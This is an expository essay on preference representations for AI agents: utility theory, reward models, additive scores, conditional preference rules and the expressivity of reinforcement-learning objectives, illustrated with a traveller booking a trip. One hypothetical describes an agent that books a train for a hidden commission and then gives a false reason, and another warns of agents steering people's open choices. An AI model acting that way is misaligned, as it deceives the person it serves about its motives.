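# How expressive an AI agent's model of human preferences must be to justify its choices

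## How an agent chooses among candidate actions

An AI agent is a program that acts for someone, for example by booking tickets, editing code or, in a robot, moving things around a kitchen. Most tasks can be done in several ways, and to choose well for a particular person, the agent needs a stored model of that person's preferences. The model can be a number for each option, a list of rules or a paragraph of text, and each form has limits. A list of prohibitions can rule out a flight but can't mark it as slightly better than another. Numbers can rank the two flights or score them as equal, but can't show that the person finds them incomparable. The *expressivity* of a form is the range of preferences it can encode exactly. If an agent's model leaves out a distinction the person makes, the agent may choose wrongly, or may choose acceptably but have no true reason to give.

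### Generate, evaluate, select

The usual design has three parts. A generator produces *candidate actions*, the options the agent chooses from. The agent evaluates each candidate using a *preference representation*, the formal object that stores the person's preferences. A *selection rule* then determines which action the agent chooses based on these evaluations, and by far the most common rule is to pick the candidate with the highest score.

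The simplest working method for choosing among a language model's responses is best-of-N sampling. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) defines its parts. A language model maps a prompt to a probability distribution over responses. A reward model is a function r(x, y) that assigns a real number to a prompt x and a response y, and for a fixed prompt, a higher number means a preferable response. Best-of-N draws N responses independently, computes the reward of each and returns the one with the highest reward. In *StoryAlign* (2026), for instance, a language model writes 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and a reward model picks one story per premise. Human annotators ranked the same 16 stories. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, the paper's own model picked the lower-ranked story in fewer than 30% of cases.

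Agents can run the same loop over whole attempts at a task. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 attempt each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long jobs in a command-line shell, five times. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the attempts in pairs and scored each on whether it met the specification, whether its output had the right form, and whether its logs were free of errors. The system then submitted the attempt with the best record across its comparisons. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time and the selected attempt 86.5%. A selector that always found a correct attempt when there was one would have reached 92.1%, so selection gained 3.4 of a possible 9 percentage points. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes more generally that extra candidates help only if they are diverse and the selector is reliable.

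The loop can also run at every step. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) built an agent for simulated households that samples several possible next actions, such as "pick up the apple" or "go to the table". A verifier model judges each action correct or incorrect several times, and the agent executes the one with the highest average score. Success rates rose from 65% to 71% on one benchmark and from 44% to 49% on another. These gains required a verifier trained on synthetic mistakes; an off-the-shelf model gave no improvement.

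To evaluate an action, an agent often needs to predict its consequences, since they are mostly what matters. It can do this with a world model, which is a model that predicts the consequences of actions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models, orders the ways they can check actions by how strongly they intervene. A gate accepts or rejects a single action, a ranker selects among several, and a corrector makes the agent propose new candidates when none is good enough.

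In the shell and household tasks, success can be checked without the scores, by seeing whether the tests pass or the apple is on the counter. An agent that books travel can check much less. It can confirm that a ticket is valid and that the train runs on the day, but which valid ticket is better depends on what the traveller prefers. If the preference representation gets that wrong, no later test will show it.

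Mara wants an agent to book her a trip to her sister's recital, which she has promised to attend. The agent finds a fast flight for £90 with high emissions, a slow train for £140 with low emissions, and a late flight for £40 that lands after the recital starts. Mara cannot rank the fast flight against the train, because she cares about money, time and emissions but has no view on how to trade the first two against the third here. She rules out the late flight because no saving would make her break her promise.

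### Preference relations and utility functions

A *preference relation* is the set of a person's judgments of the form "A is at least as good as B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses these judgments to define the other ways a person can compare two options. She *strictly prefers* A to B if she judges A at least as good as B but does not judge B at least as good as A. She is *indifferent* if she makes both judgments, and the options are *incomparable* for her if she makes neither. Mara strictly prefers the fast flight to the late one, and the train to the late flight. She judges neither the fast flight nor the train at least as good as the other, so those two are incomparable for her.

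People easily mistake incomparability for indifference, because in both cases the person prefers neither option. The difference shows when one option gets slightly better. If Mara were indifferent, a pound off the train fare would make her prefer the train, but because she finds the options incomparable, it might not.

A *utility function* u assigns each option a number so that u(A) is at least u(B) exactly when the person considers A at least as good as B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the person's preferences are complete (the person ranks any two options or considers them equal) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). Completeness is necessary because any two numbers are either equal, which means indifference, or unequal, which means a strict preference. Mara neither prefers one of the fast flight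 and the train nor is indifferent between them, so no utility function can represent her preferences.

A goal would be a simpler representation. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Preference*, defines an achievement goal as a proposition that the agent wants to be true in the final state, such as "Sam has coffee". "Mara is in her seat for the opening" is also an achievement goal. It rules out the late flight but can't rank an on-time flight against the train. For trade-offs, the textbook uses richer preferences and distinguishes *ordinal* information, which gives only the order (Sam likes cappuccino better than black coffee, and black coffee better than tea), from *cardinal* information, which also gives magnitudes (how much mess Sam will tolerate for an exceptionally good cup).

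Ordinal numbers are enough for choosing among outcomes that are certain, but not for choosing among gambles, as an example from the encyclopedia shows. An even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers represent only order, the 5 can be changed to a 10, because that outcome still ranks highest. The second gamble then averages 5 and looks better, although no preference among the outcomes has changed.

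### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Chance always comes in. The fast flight is really a high probability of a good evening and a small probability of a long wait at the gate. Decision theorists call an option of this kind a *lottery*: a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences over lotteries a single numerical scale can capture. They needed four axioms:

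- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the person holds at least one of them to be at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the same chance of some third outcome dilutes both.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

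Their theorem runs in both directions. A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of outcome $O_k$. The function is cardinal, and unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The encyclopedia's example has a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok has to be 3/4. Set them at 1 and 5 instead, and Bangkok has to be 4, still three quarters of the way up.

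This result requires only four short axioms, and it explains much of the appeal of a single score. An agent with the right u for a person could evaluate any gamble on her behalf by computing one sum. But a person who violates any of the axioms has no such u.

Whether it is reasonable to demand completeness depends on what preferences are. If "Mara prefers A" only means "Mara would choose A", her preferences are automatically complete, because she will choose one vehicle or another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preference to be a judgment that explains choice, and many of them deny that rationality requires a judgment on every pair. Its example compares two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Most decision theorists do ask for something weaker, that one could fill the gaps without breaking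 the other requirements. Mara's gap meets this weaker requirement, because she could coherently rank the flight above the train, below it or level with it.

Some people also doubt the continuity axiom. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death, however small, for $10, but they accept such a risk when they cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 note.

### Scores from comparisons

Hardly anyone builds a reward model by offering people lotteries over Cardiff and Amsterdam. The standard method is to show them two responses, ask which is better and fit scores to the answers. The *Bradley–Terry model* connects the scores to the answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method, write it as

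$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses and P is the probability that a person picks A. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.2. The difference is 0.8, $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45, and the probability is 1/1.45, or about 69%. Scores of 102.0 and 101.2 would give the same 69%, since only the difference enters.

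Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from observed choices. Engineers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The score is often a weighted sum. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes the usual assumption as a linear utility, in which the model turns each option into a long list of features (4,096 in the paper's experiments), multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The scores rank responses to the same prompt but, as Jacobson and colleagues point out, they can't be compared between prompts, because the training data only compare responses to the same prompt.

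Suppose Mara answers ten questions that each force her to choose between the train and the fast flight, and she picks the train six times and the flight four. The model fits a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in the train's favour. Someone with a slight but real preference for trains could have produced exactly the same data. A selection rule that takes the highest score will then book the train every time, not six times in ten.

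### One weighted score for Mara's trip

Suppose the agent scores each option using weights that anyone can read. It subtracts the price in pounds, e points for high emissions and m points for missing the opening. Assume that the late flight emits as much as the fast one and that m is 1,000.

| Candidate | Price | Emissions | On time for the opening | Score if e = 40 | Score if e = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
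| Fast flight | £90 | high | yes | −130 | −150 |
| Slow train | £140 | low | yes | −140 | −140 |
| Late flight | £40 | high | no | −1,080 | −1,100 |

The score ranks the late flight last at either value of e, which is consistent with Mara's promise. That flight would have to save £1,000 to tie with the fast flight. Strictly, this distorts her preferences, because m puts a price on a promise she wouldn't break for any amount. But the largest saving on offer is £100, so the score matches her preferences on this menu.

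No value of e preserves her other judgment. The fast flight ranks higher if e is below 50, and the train ranks higher if e is above 50. At exactly 50 they tie, but that doesn't match her judgment either, because the train would then rank higher if its fare dropped by a pound. Setting e fills her gap in one of these three ways on her behalf.

Coarser scores have the same problem. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of trip planning for groups, instructs agents to maximise a sum in which a strong preference counts +2 if the plan satisfies it and −2 if not, and a weak one +1 or −1. If Mara's promise is entered as a strong preference, and "under £100" and "low emissions" as weak ones, the fast flight and the train tie again, at 2, and the late flight scores −2. One more weak preference, perhaps for a window seat, would break the tie. The promise is also less safe here than in the table. Satisfying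 a strong preference rather than violating it adds four points, and satisfying a weak one adds two, so three more weak preferences that only the late flight satisfied would give it the highest score even though Mara would miss the recital.

Finer scores, if anything, make this problem worse. Kwok and colleagues compared a correct and a failed attempt at one shell task. A judge that gave whole marks from 1 to 5 tied them in 88 of 100 evaluations. When they replaced the single mark with the average of the five possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, there were no ties, and the correct attempt scored higher 69 times and the failed one 31 times. This was mostly an improvement for that task, because one attempt was correct and the ties had hidden it. But neither Mara's flight nor her train is better than the other, and a continuous score will nearly always rank one higher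 anyway.

Mara may well be content with either ticket. But if she asks the agent why it booked the train, it can only answer that the train scored ten points higher with e at 60. That lead depends on a weight for emissions that she never gave the agent.

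## What it means for a preference representation to be expressive

No value of e made the weighted score match Mara's judgments about the fast flight and the train. Asking her more questions would not have helped, because no setting of the score matches what she thinks. This is a limit on the score's expressivity. The expressivity of a form of representation depends only on which preferences it can encode under some choice of settings, regardless of how anyone would find those settings.

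A *formalism* is a kind of preference representation, such as weighted sums or lists of conditional rules. Given a set of outcomes, each choice of weights or rules encodes one preference relation over them, and the formalism's expressivity is the set of all the relations it can encode. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, Fargier and Mengin (2021) call one formalism *at least as expressive* as another if it can encode every relation that the other can, and *strictly more expressive* if it can also encode a relation that the other can't. Sometimes each formalism can encode a relation that the other can't, so neither is more expressive.

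Their comparison covers *preorders*, which are transitive relations in which every option is at least as good as itself. A preorder may contain incomparable pairs of options, and is called *complete* if it has none.

In *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation* (2004), Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues sorted eight logic-based formalisms this way. In one of them, a person lists goals with a penalty for missing each, and the outcome with the lowest total penalty is best. Penalties can encode every complete preorder and nothing else, so no list of penalties can leave the flight and the train unranked, as Mara does.

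Another of the eight formalisms uses priorities instead of penalties and can encode every preorder, complete or not. It compares two outcomes by the goals that only one of them satisfies. The outcome with the highest-priority goal among these wins, and if each has a goal at that top level, they are incomparable. Suppose Mara ranks "on time" first, and "under £100" and "low emissions" equal second. Both the fast flight and the train beat the late flight because they get her there on time. The fast flight meets the price goal and the train meets the emissions goal, so those two are incomparable, and taking a pound off the train fare doesn't change that. This formalism encodes all her judgments about the three tickets.

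### Counting the rankings that additive scores can produce

Penalties can represent every complete preorder because a goal can be any logical combination of attributes, such as "a hotel room if and only if she stays for dinner". Many scoring systems instead give each attribute its own weight, so they cannot represent every complete preorder.

Suppose the agent also plans Mara's evening after the recital. It decides whether she stays for dinner, has a hotel room and gets a window seat on the way home. These three yes/no attributes give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes, and there are 8! = 40,320 ways to rank them without ties. An additive score gives each attribute a weight and adds up the weights of the attributes that are present.

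If three attributes have positive weights a < b < c, the ranking from worst to best must start with no attributes, then a alone, then b alone, and end with a and c, then b and c, then all three. Only the order of c alone and a and b together can vary. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, c alone ranks higher, but with weights of 2, 3 and 4 it ranks lower, so two rankings are possible. There are also six ways to order the attributes by weight and eight ways to choose which attributes are good to have and which are bad. Additive scores can therefore produce 2 × 6 × 8 = 96 rankings, or one in 420 of all strict rankings of the eight combinations.

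The share falls fast as attributes are added. With four attributes, the 2 in this calculation becomes 14, according to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*. That makes 14 × 24 × 16 = 5,376 rankings out of about 21 trillion, or roughly one in 3.9 billion.

Additive scores cannot represent some ordinary rankings. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (Beveridge and Calaway, 2018) describes a shopper who most wants burgers and buns, then only burgers, then neither, and least of all only buns. Mara might feel the same way about dinner and a hotel room. If she stays for dinner, she will miss the last train and want a room, but if she skips dinner, she would rather go home than pay for one. Suppose she also slightly prefers having a window seat in every case. The table lists her ranking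 from best to worst.

| Dinner | Hotel room | Window seat | Score with a bonus for dinner and room together |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 7 |
| yes | yes | no | 6 |
| yes | no | yes | 4 |
| yes | no | no | 3 |
| no | no | yes | 1 |
| no | no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | −1 |
| no | yes | no | −2 |

No additive score produces this ranking, because the hotel room's weight would have to be both above and below zero. The first and third rows differ only in the room, and the first is better, so the weight must be above zero. The fifth and seventh rows also differ only in the room, and the fifth is better, so the weight must be below zero.

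The scores in the last column do match her ranking. They give 3 points for dinner, −2 for the room and 1 for the window seat, plus a bonus of 5 for having both dinner and the room. If every combination of attributes had its own bonus like this, scores could produce any of the 40,320 rankings.

Conditional rules can also represent Mara's whole ranking. Fargier and Mengin study formalisms made of statements such as "if I go now, I prefer to fly", some with a clause that makes them hold whatever the values of certain other attributes. Four such statements are enough to encode her ranking: dinner is better than no dinner, whatever the room and seat; with dinner, a room is better than no room, whatever the seat; without dinner, having no room is better than having one, whatever the seat; and other things equal, a window seat is better. Each statement ranks the values of a single attribute.

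Rules limited to one attribute at a time can encode some preferences that additive scores can't, but the reverse is also true. With weights of 2, 3 and 4, an outcome with only the two lighter attributes scores 5, and one with only the heaviest scores 4. No outcome ranks between these two, so a single rule would have to place the first above the second. Because they differ in all three attributes, that rule would have to rank one attribute's values whatever the other two were, and the additive ranking violates every rule of that form.

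The figure of one in 420 is a share of all possible rankings, so it doesn't estimate how often additive scores fail for real people. Most of the 40,320 rankings would be bizarre for anyone to hold. Beveridge and Calaway cite a proof that, as the number of attributes grows, a randomly chosen ranking almost certainly has no attribute or proper subset of attributes that can be ranked independently of the rest. But people's preferences are not random, and some attributes, such as the window seat here, matter in the same way whatever the others are. Pairs whose values depend on each other, like dinner and a room or burgers and buns, are also common, which is a concern for an agent that relies on additive scores.

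Even independence doesn't guarantee that an additive score exists. Suppose Mara's ranking of the outcomes on any group of attributes never depends on the other attributes. If the ranking is strict, some set of weights always fits it with up to four attributes, but with five or more there may be no such weights, a 1959 result that Conder and Slinko (2004) recount.

### Seventeen ways to specify an objective

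An agent that acts over many steps needs an objective for a whole way of behaving. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a high score. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The usual objective is a Markov reward, which scores each single step. The program adds up these scores, giving later steps less weight.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared this with 16 alternatives. They treat an objective as a ranking of policies. An environment E consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and the probabilities of the starting states. For a formalism X, they write Ord_X(E) for the set of policy rankings that X can produce in E. Their expressivity order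 is then

$$X \succeq Y \iff \text{Ord}_X(E) \supseteq \text{Ord}_Y(E) \text{ for every finite environment } E.$$

A single environment in which Y produces a ranking that X can't is enough to show that X is not at least as expressive as Y. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms and proved, for each of the 289 ordered pairs (counting each formalism paired with itself), whether the first is at least as expressive as the second.

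Many pairs turned out not to be ordered either way. Five formalisms can each produce rankings that none of the other four can:

- *Linear temporal logic* uses a formula about the whole course of events, such as "the robot eventually reaches the door and never touches the stove", and ranks policies by the probability that the formula is true. In an environment without chance, a policy that never randomises makes the formula either true or false, so three such policies can't all get different values.
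- *Limit average reward* is the average score per step over an endless run. It can't separate two policies whose behaviour differs only in an early stretch.
- *Reward machines* let the score for a step depend on a limited memory of earlier events. A tiny change in a policy always causes only a tiny change in its value, which excludes some rankings that linear temporal logic and limit average reward can produce.
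- *Outer nonlinear Markov rewards* apply a further function to the expected total. They can encode the aim of making some course of events at least 50% likely, with no interest in raising the probability beyond that.
- *Regularised reinforcement learning* adds a term that depends on the policy's own action probabilities, and so can reward or penalise randomness as such.

Markov reward is strictly less expressive than reward machines, and a later section works through some objectives that it can't encode.

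In policy orderings, the formalism at the top of the order, the designer writes down the ranking of all policies. This makes it at least as expressive as any other formalism by definition, but also of little practical help. The two formalisms just below it can each express rankings that the other can't. One lets the designer assign any number to each policy. The other scores each policy on several rewards and then ranks the lists of scores, which allows priorities too strict for a single number to represent.

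Subramani and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that no formalism is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general, and leave the trade-off between expressivity and tractability to future work. Some of their proofs show why the extra expressivity may be hard to use. One requires a separate reward function for every possible combination of state, action and next state, which means 500 functions for 10 states and 5 actions. Another encodes an entire course of events in a single real number, which a computer with finite precision can't do.

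The upper part of the order may also be unnecessary. One formalism gives any number to each complete course of events and ranks policies by the expected value. If only finitely many courses are possible and a person judges policies by the chances they give to each, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that every ranking this formalism can't express violates continuity or independence. For example, someone who only wants at least a 50% chance of success is indifferent between a 100% and a 60% chance. If each is combined with an even chance of certain failure, they become 50% and 30%, and the person now prefers the first because only it meets the threshold. Independence forbids this switch from indifference to preference. The proofs don't show whether the person should give up the threshold or independence asks too much.

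The comparison also depends on how each study measures expressiveness. Subramani and colleagues require every objective to produce a total preorder, in which any two policies are ranked or equal, so their study excludes incomparability. Even policy orderings, which encode everything by this measure, could not encode Mara's view that the flight and the train are incomparable. Coste-Marquis and colleagues use a broader measure that distinguishes incomparable options from equal ones, but they also assume transitivity, so both studies exclude preferences that run in a circle.

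Expressiveness also depends on the kind of policy. The 289 results concern policies that react only to the current state. If policies can use memory, reward machines can distinguish between some policies that a formalism near the top of the order must treat as equal.

### Succinctness, identifiability and tractability

The lecture notes *Preference Representation in Combinatorial Domains* (Endriss, 2006) list expressive power as one of five criteria for choosing a preference language. The others are how short the descriptions are, how hard it is to compute with them, how hard it is to get the information from people, and how close the language is to the way people talk. A language can be expressive and still do badly on the other four.

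One formalism is at least as *succinct* as another if it can encode everything the other encodes in descriptions that are at most polynomially longer, meaning that some fixed power of the original length bounds the new one. Take the statement "being on time is better, whatever else happens". In a formalism without the "whatever else" clause, each statement holds all unmentioned attributes fixed. Between the two options being compared, every other yes/no attribute can stay the same, change from yes to no, or change from no to yes, and the formalism needs a separate statement for each combination. Fargier and Mengin calculate that this takes 3ⁿ statements for n other attributes, which is 59,049 statements for ten attributes. Both formalisms can encode the preference, so this example shows no difference in expressivity.

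None of the eight formalisms that Coste-Marquis and colleagues studied is the most succinct. For each one, there is another that can sometimes express the same preferences in an enormously shorter description. For example, the priorities that captured Mara's ticket preferences can briefly encode a relation in which every outcome ranks equally with its exact opposite and is incomparable with everything else. Statements of the form "other things being equal, I prefer this to that" can also encode every preorder, but they need exponential space for this relation.

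A preference is *identifiable* from some kind of data if no other preference that the formalism allows would produce the same data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a common model of choice. For two options, it works like the Bradley–Terry model with both scores multiplied by a number β, which measures how reliably a person picks what she prefers. With β at 1, the earlier scores of 2.0 for A and 1.2 for B give a 69% chance that she picks A. If the scores are swapped and β is −1, the chance is still 69%, although she now prefers B and tends to choose against her own preference. The choices alone can't rule out this implausible explanation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule it out either.

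More expressivity can make this problem worse. A formalism without incomparability allows only two explanations of Mara's ten forced answers, a slight preference or noise around indifference. Adding incomparability allows a third, and the answers don't favour any of the three.

*Tractability* is about computing time. Fargier and Mengin give the example of a holiday planner who prefers city 3 to city 1, other things equal, and prefers flying to driving if she leaves now. If she leaves now, flying to city 3 is better than driving to city 1, but no single statement covers that comparison. A program has to find the chain in which flying to city 3 beats flying to city 1, which beats driving to city 1. With many attributes, finding a chain can take impractically long. In a *lexicographic preference tree*, the program only follows branches down to the first attribute, or group of attributes, on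 which the two options differ. Trees can encode every preorder too, so they are faster without being less expressive.

### If any behaviour maximises some utility function

A sceptic may think that all this comparing is empty, because a utility function can already represent anything. Suppose the agent books Mara the late flight at 9:14 on a Tuesday. Define a function that gives 1 to the late flight booked at 9:14 on that Tuesday and 0 to everything else. The agent has maximised it. The same trick works for any behaviour at all:

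$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \text{ is exactly what happened} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related complaint when they call expected-utility analyses only weakly informative about how AI systems behave.

The trick only matches one choice, while expressivity concerns whole preference relations. A function that takes only the values 0 and 1 puts one outcome first and ties all the others, so it can't encode Mara's ranking of eight different evenings. A utility function also can't encode incomparability, however finely someone describes the outcomes.

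A more careful sceptic would change the description of the outcomes. Additive scores could not rank Mara's evenings with the original three attributes, but they can if "dinner and a room together" counts as a fourth, weighted by the bonus of 5 in the table. With enough extra attributes, additive scores can produce all 40,320 rankings. This version of the objection is correct, so the expressivity of additive scores depends on which attributes they add up. The same is true of the reward models that take a weighted sum of 4,096 learned features. A feature may itself stand for a combination, so we can infer little about what these models can encode from the fact that the sum is linear.

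Outcomes need a fixed description before anyone can compare ways of representing preferences over them. The philosopher John Broome discussed how to fix one in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using the example of Maurice, who would choose Rome over mountaineering and home over Rome, but mountaineering over home. No utility function over these three outcomes fits his choices, but one does fit if "staying home" and "staying home after turning down the mountains" are different outcomes. However, if anyone may split outcomes whenever it is convenient, no pattern of choice can count as intransitive. Broome's answer is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The minute at which an agent booked a flight is not such a difference, but the cowardice Maurice sees in staying home when he could have gone climbing might be.

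This rule relies on a view about which preferences are rational, and people will disagree about Maurice. The problem is somewhat easier for an agent with one user, because the distinctions should be the ones that user would recognise as mattering. The agent's designers should settle these distinctions before looking at the choices they want to explain. The list of attributes is then a substantive part of the preference representation, and leaving one out can do as much damage as choosing the wrong kind of score.

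The function that gives 1 to what happened also fails in practice because it can't guide a new choice. When Mara next needs a ticket, every option scores 0. A preference representation is useful to an agent only if what it encodes from past answers helps the agent compare new options.

The more expressive a representation is, the less guidance each answer gives about other cases. If Mara's preferences over the evening are additive, then learning that she wants a room when she stays for dinner settles that she wants one in every other case too. But if they could be any of the 40,320 rankings, she might not want a room when she goes straight home. Identifying one ranking among 96 takes at least 7 yes/no answers in the worst case, compared with at least 16 for one among 40,320. A designer who adds attributes and bonuses to be safe therefore increases the number of questions somebody has to answer.

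### Expressive enough for a class of decisions

Few agents need to encode a person's whole preference relation. Coste-Marquis and colleagues point out that translating a complete preorder from one formalism to another is much harder than preserving only the options that nothing beats. A single yes/no formula can mark those options, but in general it can't represent how the rest compare. An agent that just has to pick well may need only the easier translation.

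That suggests a weaker requirement. A representation is *expressive enough* for a class of decisions if an agent using it with its selection rule always picks an option to which the person prefers no other on the menu. Suppose Mara has already booked dinner, so every evening the agent considers includes it. An additive score with 2 for a room and 1 for a window seat then ranks the four remaining outcomes exactly as she does. The score would not match her ranking of all eight outcomes, but the agent never faces the other four.

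If the restaurant cancels, however, an agent using the same score would book her a hotel room that she would rather not have, and nothing in the score would show that the agent had left the range where the score works. Subramani and colleagues compare full rankings of policies, not just the best policy, for a similar reason. Training often fails to reach the best policy, and an objective that ranks the others correctly can still steer training towards a better one. The class of decisions therefore has to include any that the agent may face when its first plan fails.

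The weighted score from the first section is expressive enough for the three tickets whether e is 40 or 60, because neither of the other tickets beats the one it picks.

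## When a preference justifies a choice

When e is 60, the agent books the train. Mara doesn't prefer either flight to the train, so she has no complaint about the ticket. But she may object to the agent's reason for booking it, which relies on a weight she never gave. To judge whether this matters, we need to distinguish what caused the booking, what explains it and what would justify it.

The cause of the booking was the train's higher score. An explanation also covers why the scores came out that way. For example, the designers may have set e at 60 because earlier customers had paid about that much to avoid high emissions. To justify the booking, the agent needs a reason that counts in favour of the train for Mara, and what other customers paid is not such a reason.

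*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) distinguishes reasons that explain a preference from reasons that justify it. A *motivating reason* is a proposition that can affect what someone actually prefers, while a *normative reason* can affect what she ought to prefer. For example, a policy maker may support invading an oil-producing country because she expects cheap oil. That explains her preference, but hardly any mainstream theory of just war would accept it as a justification.

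A preference can also be *justifiable* without being justified, if good reasons, acceptably weighed, would have led to it but the person formed it in another way. Suppose an agent books the train because the railway pays a commission, then tells Mara that it was thinking of emissions. The booking is justifiable, but the stated reason is false. The agent with e at 60 has a different fault, which Dietrich and List think is less commonly recognised. It responds to price and emissions, which do matter to Mara, but weighs them differently from how she does.

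### The central argument

When an agent acts for someone, that person's preferences are the obvious place to look for a justification. The argument that this requires an expressive representation has four premises:

1. A choice made for someone is justified by her preferences only if they don't favour another available option.
2. An agent can check this only through its representation of her preferences.
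3. A representation that merges or reorders options the person distinguishes gives the wrong verdict on some menu.
4. People draw distinctions that common representations merge or reorder.

If all four are true, there are menus on which an agent with such a representation can't tell whether its choice is justified.

The first premise sets only a minimum requirement. It implies that Mara's preferences can't justify booking the late flight while the fast one is available, but not that they justify every booking that passes this test. The second reflects that the agent can't look into Mara's mind and has to consult what it has stored about her. The fourth is an empirical claim, and later sections give the evidence for each kind of distinction.

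The third premise is easy to prove for strict preferences. Suppose Mara strictly prefers A to B, and the menu contains only those two options. If the representation scores them equally, the selection rule may choose either, and B would be wrong. If it scores B higher, the rule will choose B. So whenever the representation fails to capture a strict preference, the verdict is wrong on at least the menu containing just that pair.

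For example, suppose a second website sells Mara's fast flight for £99. She would rather pay £90, but the coarse score that counts only whether a ticket costs under £100 gives both offers 2 points, so the agent may book the more expensive one. She would lose only £9, but the booking fails the test in the first premise. An agent that left out her promise would do worse. It would book the late flight, because it costs £50 less than the fast one and has the same emissions.

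Ranking the flight against the train is a different kind of mistake. It is false that the train is better, but the booking still passes the test. It will pass with any score that gives A a higher number than B whenever Mara strictly prefers A to B. If she preferred another ticket to the one the agent took, that ticket would have scored higher and the agent would have taken it instead. For a finite list of options, such a score always exists if her strict preferences are transitive. One way to build it is to give each option a point for every option she strictly prefers it to. The fast flight and the train get one point each, and the late flight gets none. If she strictly prefers A to B, A gets a point for B and for every option B gets a point for, so A scores higher.

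In a single choice, incomparability never forces a numerical agent to take something the person would reject. The argument is strong where a representation loses strict preferences, and weaker where it only ranks options the person has left unranked. But adding these rankings can be a problem even when no single choice is wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that AI systems might reliably promote some outcomes over others before people have formed a preference between them, for instance by steering people into particular careers. An agent with e at 60 sends Mara by train every time. This hardly matters for one recital, but an agent that treated her career the same way would be deciding something she had left open.

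### Which axioms an agent needs in order to choose

One defence of filling the gaps in a preference model is that they stop an agent from acting. Bill Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers which violations of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would leave an agent unable to choose.

- **Completeness:** an agent that violates it may have no way to decide between two actions. Hibbard calls this "don't know", as opposed to the "don't care" of indifference. A voter who has never heard of either candidate is in the first position, and one who has studied both and thinks them equally suitable is in the second.
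- **Transitivity:** an agent that violates it may prefer L to K, M to L and K to M. None of the three is then preferred to both of the others.
- **Continuity:** an agent that violates it may find no probability at which a gamble between a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as one in between. But it is looking for the action it prefers, not for a point of balance, so it can still decide.
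- **Independence:** this axiom compares gambles that share an outcome. Hibbard treats an outcome as the whole history of an agent's actions and observations. Two different actions lead to different histories, so their gambles share no outcome, and a violation doesn't prevent a decision.

Hibbard adds that violating continuity or independence can still make an agent's decisions change in unintuitive ways as its probability estimates change. But on this view, only completeness and transitivity are necessary for choosing. They are also sufficient, because any complete and transitive ranking of a countable set of histories has a utility function, and taking expected values extends the ranking to gambles in a way that satisfies the other two axioms.

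With that extension, the designer also chooses an attitude to risk that the person may never have expressed. Many utility functions fit the same ranking of outcomes, but they can rank gambles differently. In the earlier example, changing a 5 to a 10 made the riskier gamble look better.

The claim about completeness is also too strong. Mara knows the price, duration and emissions of both tickets, so the gap in her preferences doesn't come from ignorance. An agent that stores her preferences with the gap intact can still act on them by discarding the late flight, which she likes less than the other two, and taking either of those.

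### Optimal and maximal choice

The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gave this way of choosing a general form. Write $x \succeq y$ for "x is at least as good as y" and $x \succ y$ for a strict preference. For a menu S, the optimal and maximal options are

$$\text{Opt}(S) = \{x \in S : x \succeq y \text{ for every } y \in S\},$$

$$\text{Max}(S) = \{x \in S : \text{there is no } y \in S \text{ with } y \succ x\}.$$

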